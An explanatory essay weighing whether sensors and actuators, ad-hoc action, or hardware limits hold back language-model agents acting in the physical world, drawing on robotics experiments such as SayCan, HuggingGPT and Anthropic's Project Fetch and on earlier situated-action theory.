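# Are sensors and actuators a real barrier to language-model agents acting in the world?

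## What an agent needs in order to act in the world

A language-model agent is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, that runs in a loop, receiving observations, choosing an action or calling a tool, and getting the result before it chooses again. Such agents already write software and operate computers. To act in the physical world, they also need sensors and actuators. A sensor is anything that gives the agent information about its surroundings, such as a camera, a force gauge or (on a computer) a screenshot. An actuator is anything that carries out the agent's choices, such as a motor, a gripper or a mouse click. People disagree about whether sensors and actuators are what now keeps these agents from acting competently in the physical world.

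One answer is that sensors and actuators exist, connect easily to a language model and no longer limit what it can do. A second is that they were never the obstacle, and that the hard part is ad-hoc action, working out on the spot what to do in a situation that no plan or training case covered. The third is that the hardware still falls short, above all in touch and in hands. Seth Herd and JoeTheUser debated the first two positions in 2023, and robotics has changed a good deal since.

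### Fetching a mug

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a mug from a kitchen it has never been in. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* explains that the older way to program such a robot is to write down every action in advance, with the conditions it requires and the effects it will have. That works in a factory but fails in a kitchen, because every kitchen is arranged differently and programmers cannot foresee all the arrangements.

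A robot agent starts with a picture from its camera, which shows a counter, a sink and two closed cupboards. The language model receives the picture along with the request and uses its general knowledge of kitchens to choose to open the left cupboard. That choice is only text, so a motor policy, a trained network that turns sensor readings and a goal into coordinated movement, has to convert it into the motion of an arm. One important kind of motor policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction, outputs robot movements, and learns mostly by copying recorded demonstrations. The motors in the arm and gripper then carry out the movement. The camera takes another picture, which shows whether the door opened, and the model chooses again. The software that passes the pictures to the model, keeps its memory and executes its actions is called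 the harness.

The second picture matters as much as the first. If the gripper slipped off the handle, a robot following a fixed plan would push its hand into a closed door. Engineers call this acting in an open loop, while a robot that checks the result and corrects its actions is working in a closed loop. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a closed loop the defining feature of the systems it surveys. The agent must use what it observes during the task to decide whether to continue, gather more information, revise the plan or recover from a failure. The survey does not count a robot as agentic merely because its joints correct their own position errors. Those corrections are also closed loops, but they run inside the agent's loop and much faster.

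### How much the model has to specify

An agent's control interface is the kind of command it can give a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested the same language models with several interfaces, from setting motor torques directly, through writing a controller program, up to steering a pretrained motor policy. These options can be pictured as a ladder. The rates below are rough because robots differ, and they come mainly from those tests, from Qin and colleagues, and from a survey by Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*.

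| Control interface | What the agent sends | What the layers below it do | How often the agent must send a new command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | How hard each joint should turn | Regulate the motor current | About 80 to 1,000 times a second |
| Joint position | An angle for each joint | Work out the torque that closes the gap | About 5 to 200 times a second |
| Hand movement | Where the gripper should go and which way it should point | Work out the joint angles, and often the path too | Up to 50 times a second when steering continuously; once per movement if software plans the path |
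| Named skill | "Open door, left cupboard" | Run a stored program or motor policy to its end | Once per skill, usually every few seconds or more |
| Plain instruction | "Get a mug out of the left cupboard" | Interpret the sentence and produce all the movement | From once a second to less than once a minute |

Most trained motor policies sit on the second or third rung. As Zhang and Deng describe it, the policy outputs a target position for each joint. A servo, a small feedback controller at the joint, compares the target with the joint's actual position and applies a torque that grows with the difference, repeating this up to a thousand times a second. This leaves the policy much less to do. The drawback is that the servo cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle, so it pushes harder until something gives way or a safety limit trips.

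An agent higher up the ladder sends fewer commands, each covering more, but it can only ask for what the layers below can do. Ishika Singh and Jesse Thomason, roboticists at the University of Southern California, encountered this limit early on. According to Scientific American, the language model in their system told the robot to set a timer on the microwave, though the robot could not hear it ring. They had to write prompts that limited the model to steps the robot needed and could perform.

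### Latency, and why designers stack a slow planner on a fast controller

Latency is the delay between an observation and the action that responds to it. Large language models have long latency by the standards of robotics. Berman and colleagues logged reply times of about 2 to 8 seconds when the models read only text and did no extended reasoning, and usually 5 to 15 seconds when the prompt included an image or two. With a high reasoning budget, typical replies from two Claude models took 15 to 60 seconds, and some took up to three minutes.

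By contrast, the same group estimates that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested, without reasoning, could supply only 0.2 to 0.4, roughly 200 to 400 times too few. To find out what the models could do if they were faster, the researchers paused the simulated physics while waiting for each reply. They did not do this for the robot arm, because it is bolted in place and does not fall over while it waits.

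How much latency hurts depends on whether the scene changes while the model is reasoning. A delay matters little if a mug is sitting on a shelf. But if the mug is sliding out of a robot's gripper and the language model's call is the only control loop, the robot can't respond until the next round of reasoning. Zhang and Deng raise this problem with robots that a general-purpose model drives by writing programs. They say each call takes tens of seconds, so the plan may be out of date by the time the arm moves.

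The usual remedy is to divide the work by speed. Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, gave the reason when it introduced *Helix*. Models that understand images and language are general but not fast, while motor policies are fast but not general. Placing the first above the second lets each make up for the other's weakness. According to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*, the successor system has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and sequences behaviours, the middle one produces joint targets 200 times a second, and the bottom one handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

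The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the slow layer as giving the fast layer a subgoal, a choice of skill or a sentence, then monitoring whether it is working while the fast layer keeps the robot moving. This works because some commands stay valid longer than others. An instruction to open the left cupboard is probably still right five seconds after the model's last observation, but one to turn the elbow two degrees very likely isn't.

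Language models used to control robots vary widely in speed. In the two-layer systems that Zhang and Deng review, a fairly small model of one to seven billion parameters plans 7 to 10 times a second, above a controller that runs 120 to 200 times a second. A frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra is about a hundred times slower than that planner. People may mean either kind of model when they say that a language model "controls" a robot.

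The fast layer can also miss changes around the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes 50 to 300 milliseconds per pass, but joint servos need a new target at least 50 times a second. Designers therefore have the VLA output a chunk of movement lasting half a second to two seconds, then compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. The VLA does not react to anything new during the part of the chunk that the robot executes. If the mug tips over halfway through, only the servos respond, and they just hold the positions they were given.

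The planner's message also leaves out some of what the controller could use. A written instruction is easy for people to read and correct, but it conveys little about the exact pose of the hand and nothing about contact or timing. Some designs pass down a string of numbers taken from inside the planner, which holds more of this information but can't be read by people. Zhang and Deng describe this as trading legibility for bandwidth.

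### Acting without seeing everything

No amount of speed reveals what is behind a closed cupboard door. An agent has partial information when it cannot observe everything that bears on what it should do, and in an unfamiliar kitchen that is the normal condition. The standard mathematical treatment in AI goes back to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, who brought it over from operations research. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises it after every action and observation:

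b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world before the action, and s′ is a possible state after it. The agent takes action a and then observes o. Its old belief in s is b(s), and its new belief in s′ is b′(s′). T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a if the world is now in state s′. Σₛ means summing over every possible earlier state, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides the values it gets for all s′ by their total to make them sum to 1.

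Suppose the mug is in cupboard A with probability 0.7 and otherwise in cupboard B. Suppose also that when the robot glances into the right cupboard, it notices the mug only 80% of the time, because bowls can hide it, and that it never mistakes something else for the mug. The robot glances into A and doesn't see the mug. Glancing doesn't move the mug, so T is 1 when s′ is the same as s and 0 otherwise, and the sum returns the old beliefs, 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of not seeing the mug is 0.2 if it is in A and 1 if it is in B. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for B. The total is 0.44, so the new probability of A is 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32, and the new probability of B is about 0.68.

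The robot should try B next. A glance there has a 55% chance of finding the mug, against 25% for a second look into A, and only a much longer trip to B would change the choice. If the robot doesn't find the mug in B either, the formula puts the probability that it is in A back at exactly 0.7, because each cupboard has now had one equally fallible glance. The robot should then go back and look in A more carefully. A robot that only crossed cupboards off a list would give up at this point, even though the mug may well be behind a bowl.

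Researchers have built robots and simulations that work this way. In *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019), a simulated robot that fails to detect a block in one drawer updates its belief and plans to look in the other. In another of the paper's tasks, the robot opens a drawer to find out where the block is, even though this undoes one of its goals. *O-STaR* (2026) uses a simpler rule for household search, in which finding an object strengthens the robot's belief in that place and a miss spreads evidence evenly over the remaining places. It keeps the tallies between searches, so the robot gradually learns where a particular household keeps things. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of objects and rooms. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) treats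 the full problem as intractable for a single planner and uses two, one to order the search and one to get around the furniture.

A language-model agent doesn't usually do any of this explicitly. Its context holds its past observations as text and images, and whatever it "believes" about the mug shows only in what it does next. The formula is still a useful standard for judging its behaviour. An agent that opens cupboard A five times in a row, or never returns to it, is probably handling its evidence badly.

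The formula can only redistribute probability among the states on its list, and a state that starts at zero stays at zero if no action can bring it about. If the mug is in the dishwasher but the dishwasher isn't on the list, the robot will give it zero probability no matter how many times it looks into A and B. Adding the dishwasher to the list takes a different ability from updating correctly, one close to what people who stress ad-hoc action have in mind.

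### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about robots often conflate three questions: whether the sensors and actuators exist, whether someone can connect them to a language model, and whether the resulting system acts well.

The robotics company Figure lists cameras in its robot's head and palms, and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, which it compares to the weight of a paperclip. That looks like plenty for fetching a mug, but hardware sceptics dispute whether it is enough for harder handling tasks.

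Connecting an agent to sensors and actuators is largely a software matter. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that an update would only have to expose a robot's sensor and actuator interfaces to the agent, with no new parts on the robot, though latency and reliability would remain limits. Anthropic has been previewing a hardware standard, MHS, that lets its model coordinate several instruments through one interface. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals its view of how AI agents should interact*, the company acknowledges that agents still need expert supervision because language models have clear limits when they reason about physical equipment.

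Qin and colleagues are most cautious about how well agents act, warning that integrating the components does not necessarily make a robot more capable. One system in their survey offers agents more than a hundred robot tools, each with a description of its inputs and when to use it. The agents almost always form a valid call but choose the right tool far less often. In the kitchen, for example, an agent might issue a valid command to open the wrong cupboard.

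Most of the support for the first of the three answers is evidence that the parts exist and can be connected to a model. Someone who holds the ad-hoc view can accept both points and still answer no to the last question, while someone who holds the hardware view disputes whether good enough parts exist. The whole robot's success rate can't show which view is right, because a failed fetch may come from the camera, the motor policy, the model's choice or the delay before that choice. To tell these causes apart, experimenters have to change one and hold the others fixed.

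## The case that the parts exist and connect easily

In April 2023 Seth Herd wrote a post about Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two new language-model agents. Each broke a goal into subtasks, worked on them, called other software as needed, and determined when a subtask was done. Herd thought the early versions were limited and error-prone, but he was struck by how little work they had taken. He reported that BabyAGI took about three days to build and that GPT-4 wrote all of its code.

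He expected senses and movement to be about as easy to add. A language model could learn from a few dozen examples how to call other programs, and those programs would include vision models and various ways of producing output. A reader, JoeTheUser, replied that there might still be fundamental barriers to software that acts effectively in the world. Herd disagreed in four sentences, which amount to this argument:

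1. Networks that sense and networks that move things are well along, and they include senses and actions that people don't have.
2. A system called HuggingGPT showed that such networks are surprisingly easy to connect to a language model.
3. People act successfully in the world by combining senses, movement and error-checking, so an agent that has all of these should be able to as well.

If all that is right, no fundamental barrier is left. Herd used "error-checking" to mean a program outside the language model that calls several other networks to check whether a step was accurate and had the intended effect. His claim about easy connection is based on a single system, released only weeks before he wrote.

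### How HuggingGPT worked

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, used ChatGPT to direct the models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing trained models. Those models come with written descriptions of what they do, which a language model can read, so the researchers used the descriptions to connect ChatGPT to the other models. Suppose a user supplies a photograph and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose. HuggingGPT handles the request in four steps.

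1. **Plan.** ChatGPT breaks the request into subtasks, chosen from a menu of 24 types. Each entry in the plan has a type, a number, its inputs and a list of the earlier subtasks it depends on. Here the plan is to detect the pose in the photograph and then generate a picture from that pose and the words "a girl reading a book".
2. **Choose a model for each subtask.** The software filters the Hugging Face catalogue by type, keeps the most downloaded models and puts their descriptions into a prompt. ChatGPT picks one.
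3. **Run the models.** The picture generator needs the pose, which doesn't exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan. The plan therefore holds a placeholder, and the software swaps in the real file once the pose detector has finished. Subtasks that don't depend on one another run at the same time.
4. **Combine the results.** ChatGPT receives all the outputs and writes an answer for the user.

It is fair to call this "surprisingly easy" because the researchers could add a new model by supplying its description, without retraining anything or rewriting the prompts.

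Three human experts rated the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, 91% of the plans could run, but only 78% made sense for the request. Of the model choices, 94% could run and 84% made sense. The system satisfied the request 63% of the time. If mistakes in planning and in choosing a model were independent, both would make sense about 66% of the time (0.78 × 0.84), close to the overall success rate. So most of the failures probably came from poor plans or model choices, and relatively few from the connections or the models that did the work. With a weaker language model, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, success fell to 16%.

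Those language models are long out of date, and current ones would certainly plan better. A more lasting problem with the example is that none of the 24 subtask types moves anything. HuggingGPT had some basic perception, such as object detectors and depth estimators, but it could only produce text, images, sound and video. A photograph stays the same while a model works on it, and the model can try again after a bad result. A mug can move as a gripper closes on it, and a failed grasp might break it.

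HuggingGPT also worked in an open loop, with ChatGPT writing the whole plan in one query before any model had run. Shen and colleagues compared this with Auto-GPT, which plans one step at a time, takes many more queries and can get stuck in an endless loop after a single mistake. They wrote that planning everything at once always yields a plan but can't guarantee that each step is correct. So the system Herd cited to show easy connection did little of the error-checking that his argument also depends on.

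### What robots had already shown

Herd could have cited real robots. A year earlier Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, had connected Google's language model PaLM to a wheeled robot with one arm. Their system, SayCan, gave PaLM a list of skills to choose from, such as "pick up the sponge". Before each step it computed a score for every skill:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed from here)

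The first probability was the one PaLM assigned to the skill's description as a continuation of the instruction. The second came from a value function, a network trained to predict from the current scene whether the skill would work. The robot ran the skill with the highest score, and then the system scored all the skills again.

The system includes the second factor, the value function, because a language model asked for help with a spill may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the robot has one or can use it. When the researchers removed the value function, the share of instructions the system planned correctly fell from 84% to 67%. HuggingGPT needed only a written description to connect a part, but a robot's skills also needed a trained estimate of whether each one would work in the situation at hand.

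The team gave the robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where its skills had been practised, it chose the right skills 84% of the time and finished the job 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen the rates were 81% and 60%, so the move barely affected planning but hurt execution. Drawer skills were easy to add but unreliable. The researchers put them on the list with their value functions and wrote one more example into the prompt. PaLM then planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. Ahn and colleagues attributed the failures to the motor policy, which broke down when it had to perform several movements in a row.

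In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the language model write the robot's program. SayCan would need a trained skill to move a can a bit to the right, but a model that writes code can have the robot grasp the can, read the gripper's position, add ten centimetres and move there. It can also write simple closed loops, such as "keep moving until the camera detects an apple". The same method worked on an arm that drew shapes, an arm that moved toys around a table and a mobile robot in a kitchen. But the model could only use the perception and movement functions that engineers had supplied, and the researchers had no way to tell beforehand whether a program would be correct.

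DeepMind's Gato removed the need for a connection by using one network for both language and movement. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, turned words, pieces of images, joint readings and button presses into one kind of token and trained the network on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real arm. The researchers kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time. Gato is good evidence that one network can both talk and move, but weaker evidence that anyone can add movement to a language model that has already been trained, since Gato learned to stack real blocks from about 15,000 recorded robot episodes.

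### A robot as one more tool

The 2026 version of the argument drops most of this machinery. Language-model agents already use calculators, search engines and whole computers as tools, and Isola proposes that a robot is just another tool, with the model as its puppeteer. He lists the usual objections that language models are too slow, reason poorly about space and don't understand cause and effect in the physical world. He thinks newer models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra are starting to overcome these problems, though he calls the evidence from recent demonstrations only tantalizing.

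He is mainly interested in how fast robot intelligence could spread. At present a company usually builds the intelligence into the machine and adapts it to that body, which takes deliberate effort for every type of robot. A model in the cloud isn't tuned to any body. Once a car or a factory arm exposes its sensor and actuator commands, the same model can try to operate either, and every connected machine benefits when the model improves.

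Isola suspects that the limits of latency and reliability can be overcome, but doesn't argue for this. He concedes that reliability matters most where mistakes are dangerous, and that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He also notes that an interface that lets an agent operate a machine could be vulnerable to hackers. He makes a stronger claim than Herd did about how easily robots will connect, but a weaker one about how well they will act once connected.

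Connecting a machine takes "just a software update" only if the machine has a usable interface to expose, and plenty of equipment doesn't. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* puts the usual time to integrate a laboratory's or factory's hardware at weeks or months, because most devices don't communicate with each other and specialists have to build each link by hand. The standard, MHS, is meant to fix this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, it records what a device does and how an AI may operate it, including limits such as the speeds and angles allowed for a heavy robot arm. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) reports the company's estimate that integration will then take "hours or minutes" with any language model, not only Claude.

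That is a company's estimate for its own product at the preview stage. Still, it helps explain why HuggingGPT looked so easy. Hugging Face had already gathered a large catalogue of models with descriptions before HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to choose among them. MHS, three years later, is an attempt to do the same preparatory work for machines.

### Project Fetch

The best evidence on how easily the parts connect comes from two experiments with a robot dog. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams had a day to get an off-the-shelf Unitree Go2 to fetch a beach ball. They first drove the dog with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to its camera and its lidar, which measures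 distances with laser light, and write a program for driving it. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the dog find and fetch the ball on its own.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to this model of robot dog, and some of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of it, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, but it got usable lidar data only near the end of the day.

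Anthropic concluded that connecting to hardware and understanding it was "surprisingly difficult" for anyone, human or AI, who wants to affect the physical world through code. Claude Opus 4.1, the model its team was using, couldn't manage this step alone. Two years earlier, Herd had called connection surprisingly easy.

The experiment compared only one team with Claude and one without, over a single day. The participants also used Claude every day in their jobs, so taking it away probably slowed them more than it would slow most people. The team without Claude was quicker to write a driving program, though a cruder one, and to work out how to track the dog's position.

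In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in three trials with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task, and Claude did the rest.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that everyone completed | Lines of code written in all |
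|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The team without Claude had not finished a fifth task. With that task included, Opus 4.7 averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds, compared with 264 minutes for the people with Claude. Times varied little between trials. The model made mistakes, such as choosing an outdated algorithm for detecting the ball, but it worked around that one. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train it for robotics.

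The exact ratios are weak evidence, because each human time comes from one team of beginners, and one of those teams spent its morning on a wrong approach. The change between models is better evidence that connecting to a commercial robot with a programming interface is now easy. In August 2025 Claude couldn't connect to the dog by itself. By June 2026 it could connect, read both sensors, write a driving program and detect the ball, all within minutes.

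Fetching the ball was harder. After some practice, people using the hand controller could nudge it gently back to the patch of fake grass where the dog had started. They had to notice when the ball went off course, relate the error to their last command and adjust the next one. Claude got the dog behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but its control was too poor to return the ball to the start. The people who had reached this stage in 2025 had also failed at it.

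The robot dog's sensors and motors seem to have been good enough for the job, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made the dog fetch the ball autonomously. Claude lacked a way to turn sensor readings into small, well-timed pushes.

Despite this failure, Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current versions of Claude could program the fetch with more time and a better harness, though they haven't shown it. But they say language models have not solved robotics in general. None of their tasks required Claude to develop the low-level control that turns a command such as "walk forward" into leg movements. Berman and colleagues point out that trained walking policies are already available for most commercial robots of this kind. Ilie and colleagues also acknowledge that models may face substantial barriers to writing control policies for new tasks or designing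 their own robots.

### How much is left to error-checking

Herd's argument looks stronger on some of the questions from the previous section than on others. His remark that sensory and motor networks are well along is about whether the parts exist, and it holds better for some parts than for others. Walking policies for robot dogs are good enough to buy off the shelf, but SayCan's drawer policy failed two times out of three. HuggingGPT and Project Fetch are about whether people or models can connect the parts. HuggingGPT alone couldn't have settled that for robots, but Project Fetch largely settles it for one well-supported type of machine.

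Only the premise about error-checking concerns whether the agent then acts well. Herd supported it with the comparison to people and gave no experiment. The comparison is reasonable, since people often make mistakes and correct them. But a loop that checks for errors helps only if the agent observes something that reveals the error, recognises it as an error, can think of a better action, and still has time to take it.

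Each of these can fail separately. SayCan's value functions judged the scene before each step, but if a skill then failed, PaLM might never receive the information it needed to change its plan. During the 2025 experiment, the team with Claude had a green ball and trained its detector to look for green balls. This worked in testing, but the robot couldn't find the ball once somebody put it on the green fake grass. The camera and the connection were both fine, and a check that used the same detector would have missed the ball too. In the nudging task, anyone watching could see the ball roll off course, but it was hard to know what push would bring it back.

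So the argument needs evidence that checking works well enough on errors like these to make up for the parts' mistakes. How much reliability checking can add is partly a quantitative question, and self-driving cars provide better data on it than robot dogs do.

The answer also depends on what counts as a fundamental barrier. The claim that nothing in principle prevents a machine from acting competently in the world needs hardly any support, since people are physical systems that do so with imperfect senses and muscles. But it tells us little about agents built around language models. The more interesting claim is that ordinary engineering and better models will close the remaining gap. Project Fetch gives this claim some support. In 2025, connecting to the robot dog was the step Claude could not complete, and general improvement in the model removed the problem within a year.

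The same trend is less certain to carry over to the ball. Connecting to a robot is a programming task. Other people have documented how to do it (if not always correctly), the video feed either appears or doesn't, and a failed attempt takes only a few seconds. Trying to nudge a ball takes longer, leaves the ball somewhere new, and may not reveal whether the push was too hard, too late or slightly off centre. Someone who shares Herd's view can answer that these difficulties call for more practice and better feedback, which engineers know how to supply. That may be right, but neither HuggingGPT nor the Project Fetch results establish it.

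Herd's own forecasts are a reason for some caution about the pace. He expected the internet to be full of language-model agents within a year of his post, but later wrote that he had been wrong, partly because models had so much trouble reading web pages as text.

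## The case that the obstacle is ad-hoc action

JoeTheUser made the sceptical case in two comments under Herd's post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. (The second comment defends the claim made in the first, so the same person almost certainly wrote both.) In the first, JoeTheUser distinguished seeming smart from acting effectively, and suggested that the usual way of training a neural network may produce the appearance of intelligence without producing an agent that can act. After Herd replied, JoeTheUser gave reasons for this claim in the second comment.

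The case begins with self-driving cars, which have problems however good their sensors are, so sensors aren't the obstacle. Language models are good at gathering information and drawing conclusions from it, but worse at reconciling the outline of a situation with its details. People and animals cope with changing situations they only partly understand by staying within zones that keep them clear of several dangers. Most attempts to use deep learning in robotics have failed because generating enough data to teach a robot to act is so hard. That suggests a network can learn to handle a complex situation only from a roughly complete model of it, and such a model may not be possible for the real world.

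JoeTheUser offered this as a way the hurdle could be fundamental, and admitted that people might overcome it. Neither JoeTheUser nor Herd thought sensors were the obstacle. They disagreed about what would still be missing once the sensors and actuators were in place. When Herd suggested error-checking, JoeTheUser replied that people had tried such methods for a while without neural networks, and that the methods hadn't proved effective by themselves.

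### Outlines and particulars

Driving is weaker evidence about sensors than it seems. If driving remains hard for cars with plenty of sensors, something else must make it hard. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it normally touches only the road, so this doesn't show whether a robot hand can feel enough to take a mug from behind a bowl.

JoeTheUser's example for the claim about outlines and details was that ChatGPT, after summarising a novel, dealt badly with any further details the user supplied. That is one person's experience with a 2023 chatbot, and the cause may have been more ordinary, such as a limit on how much text the model could keep in its context. It is still easy to imagine a robot with the same weakness. An agent sent to fetch a mug starts with the general outline that mugs are usually in cupboards. The details might include a row of mugs on hooks by the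 window, a cupboard door hanging from one hinge, or a toddler sitting in front of the cupboard. Each should change what the robot does next, but instructions for fetching mugs are unlikely to mention any of them. A model might describe the toddler correctly when asked and still send the command to open the door.

In another comment, JoeTheUser made a much broader claim, that language models lack the generality to act effectively when run in a loop. Software agents now do this, so that claim is out of date. The narrower point about particulars is harder to dismiss, because a door falling on a toddler can't be undone the way a programmer's mistaken edit usually can.

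The idea of safe zones came with an example from driving. A child's ball rolls into the road, and the driver has to decide whether to slow down without knowing whether a child is running after it. Other constraints may apply at the same time, such as a van close behind or ice on the road. Any of these might matter on a given trip, though most won't.

JoeTheUser contrasted this with board games and video games, where the player gets a summary of the rules and the uncertainty consists of "known unknowns". A card player knows every card in the deck but not which one comes next. The belief formula for the mug also needs a complete list of possibilities, which is why it could never add the dishwasher.

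### Where the idea comes from

The argument is much older than language models. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman developed it at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where designers were trying to make self-explanatory office machines. They assumed that a person first has a plan and then carries it out, so a machine that recognises the plan can help. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argued instead that action consists of "necessarily ad hoc responses" to other people and to the circumstances of the moment, and that plans derive from action.

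In the preface to *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman borrows a contrast between two ways of crossing the open sea. A European navigator begins with a plotted course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, begins with the island he wants to reach and responds to wind, waves and stars as he meets them. Suchman thought that everyone acts more like the Trukese navigator than they suppose. She accepted that plans are useful. A canoeist may study rapids from the bank and decide to pass left of the big rock. That plan gets the canoe into a good position, but it doesn't cover how to use the paddle when the current catches the bow.

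Suchman's main case was a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system compared users' actions with a stored plan for the copying job, but it could detect little more than button presses and the state of the machine's own parts. It missed the users' talk and puzzled looks, which would have shown a person standing beside them that something had gone wrong. Part of the trouble was therefore limited sensing, so not all of her evidence supports JoeTheUser, who sets sensors aside.

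Suchman's most pessimistic conclusion also applies less to language models than it may seem to. She called action's dependence on context an intractable problem for projects that try to settle in advance what an instruction will mean in each situation. A language model instead interprets "get me a mug" afresh each time, with a picture of the particular kitchen in its context. It may misinterpret the request, but nobody has to list the possible kitchens beforehand.

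Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT, turned a similar view of action into a program. Their Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at killer bees. It represented things by their role at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick", and fixed connections linked those roles to moves. When a different bee started chasing the penguin, the same connections applied to it. Pengi kept no map of the maze and made no plans, but it could get behind a block, kick it at a bee and run away from danger. This showed that some activity that looks planned doesn't need a plan.

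Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, made the case with real robots. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he proposed building a robot from layers that run at the same time and each connect sensing directly to action. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a higher one steers it toward distant places. The robot doesn't need to keep a detailed model of the room because it can look again. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, summarize his position as saying that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models merely make it tractable.

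The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most doubtful about machines, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on a background of bodily skill and familiarity that nobody can write down as facts and rules. A program with a million facts about kitchens needs a way to pick the ones that matter now. If it uses rules for relevance, it needs further rules for when those apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus later criticised Brooks and Agre as well, though he shared their distaste for explicit models. He objected that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, and that Pengi's programmers had determined in advance what could matter in the game.

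These writers agree that people don't act by consulting a complete model of the situation. Brooks, Agre and Chapman took this as a hopeful sign that a machine might not need one either. JoeTheUser shares the observation about people but fears that neural networks have no alternative to a complete model. The work of Brooks, Agre and Chapman doesn't support that fear and, if anything, counts against it. Dreyfus gives it more support, but his main target was programs built from explicit rules. A trained network can pick up regularities that nobody wrote down, so his regress argument doesn't apply to it directly.

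### When an agent takes its own choice as evidence

Another commenter on Herd's post raised a more precise argument, from a DeepMind paper on sequence-prediction models. The paper appears to be *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which also uses the commenter's example of cheeseburgers and tacos. It examines what goes wrong when a model learns to predict an expert's actions and then uses those predictions to choose its own.

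Suppose one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's record learns that each box gets opened half the time and that whoever opens a box finds the prize, both of which are true of the expert.

Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. In its training data, the person who opened box 1 always found the prize there, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is still 50%, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

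The error comes down to one factor in the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, which box holds the prize), a the action and o what the agent then observes. If the agent treats its own action as it would treat the expert's, its new belief is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is how likely the expert was to take that action if θ were true. It belongs there when the agent watches the expert, because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knew. When the agent chose the action itself, the factor has to go:

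P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action as an intervention, something the agent brought about rather than observed. The agent can then learn from the action's effects but not from the fact that it chose the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's belief formula already works this way, since the action enters the formula only through what it changes and what the robot sees afterwards.

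The two boxes make the mistake look easy to catch, since the agent has only to open the box and see the frog. It's worse when the feedback is noisy. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. A rather erratic expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent that has an exact model of this expert, but doesn't know which machine is best, starts out giving each one a 20% chance. Say it tries machine 3. The formulas give these beliefs:

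| What happens | Belief that machine 3 is best, if the agent counts its own choice as evidence | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| Machine 3 pays | 82% | 43% |
| Machine 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the bottom row, the deluded agent loses on machine 3 and becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best. The expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best as if it isn't, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't the best as if it is. Because the agent treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the choice outweighs the loss.

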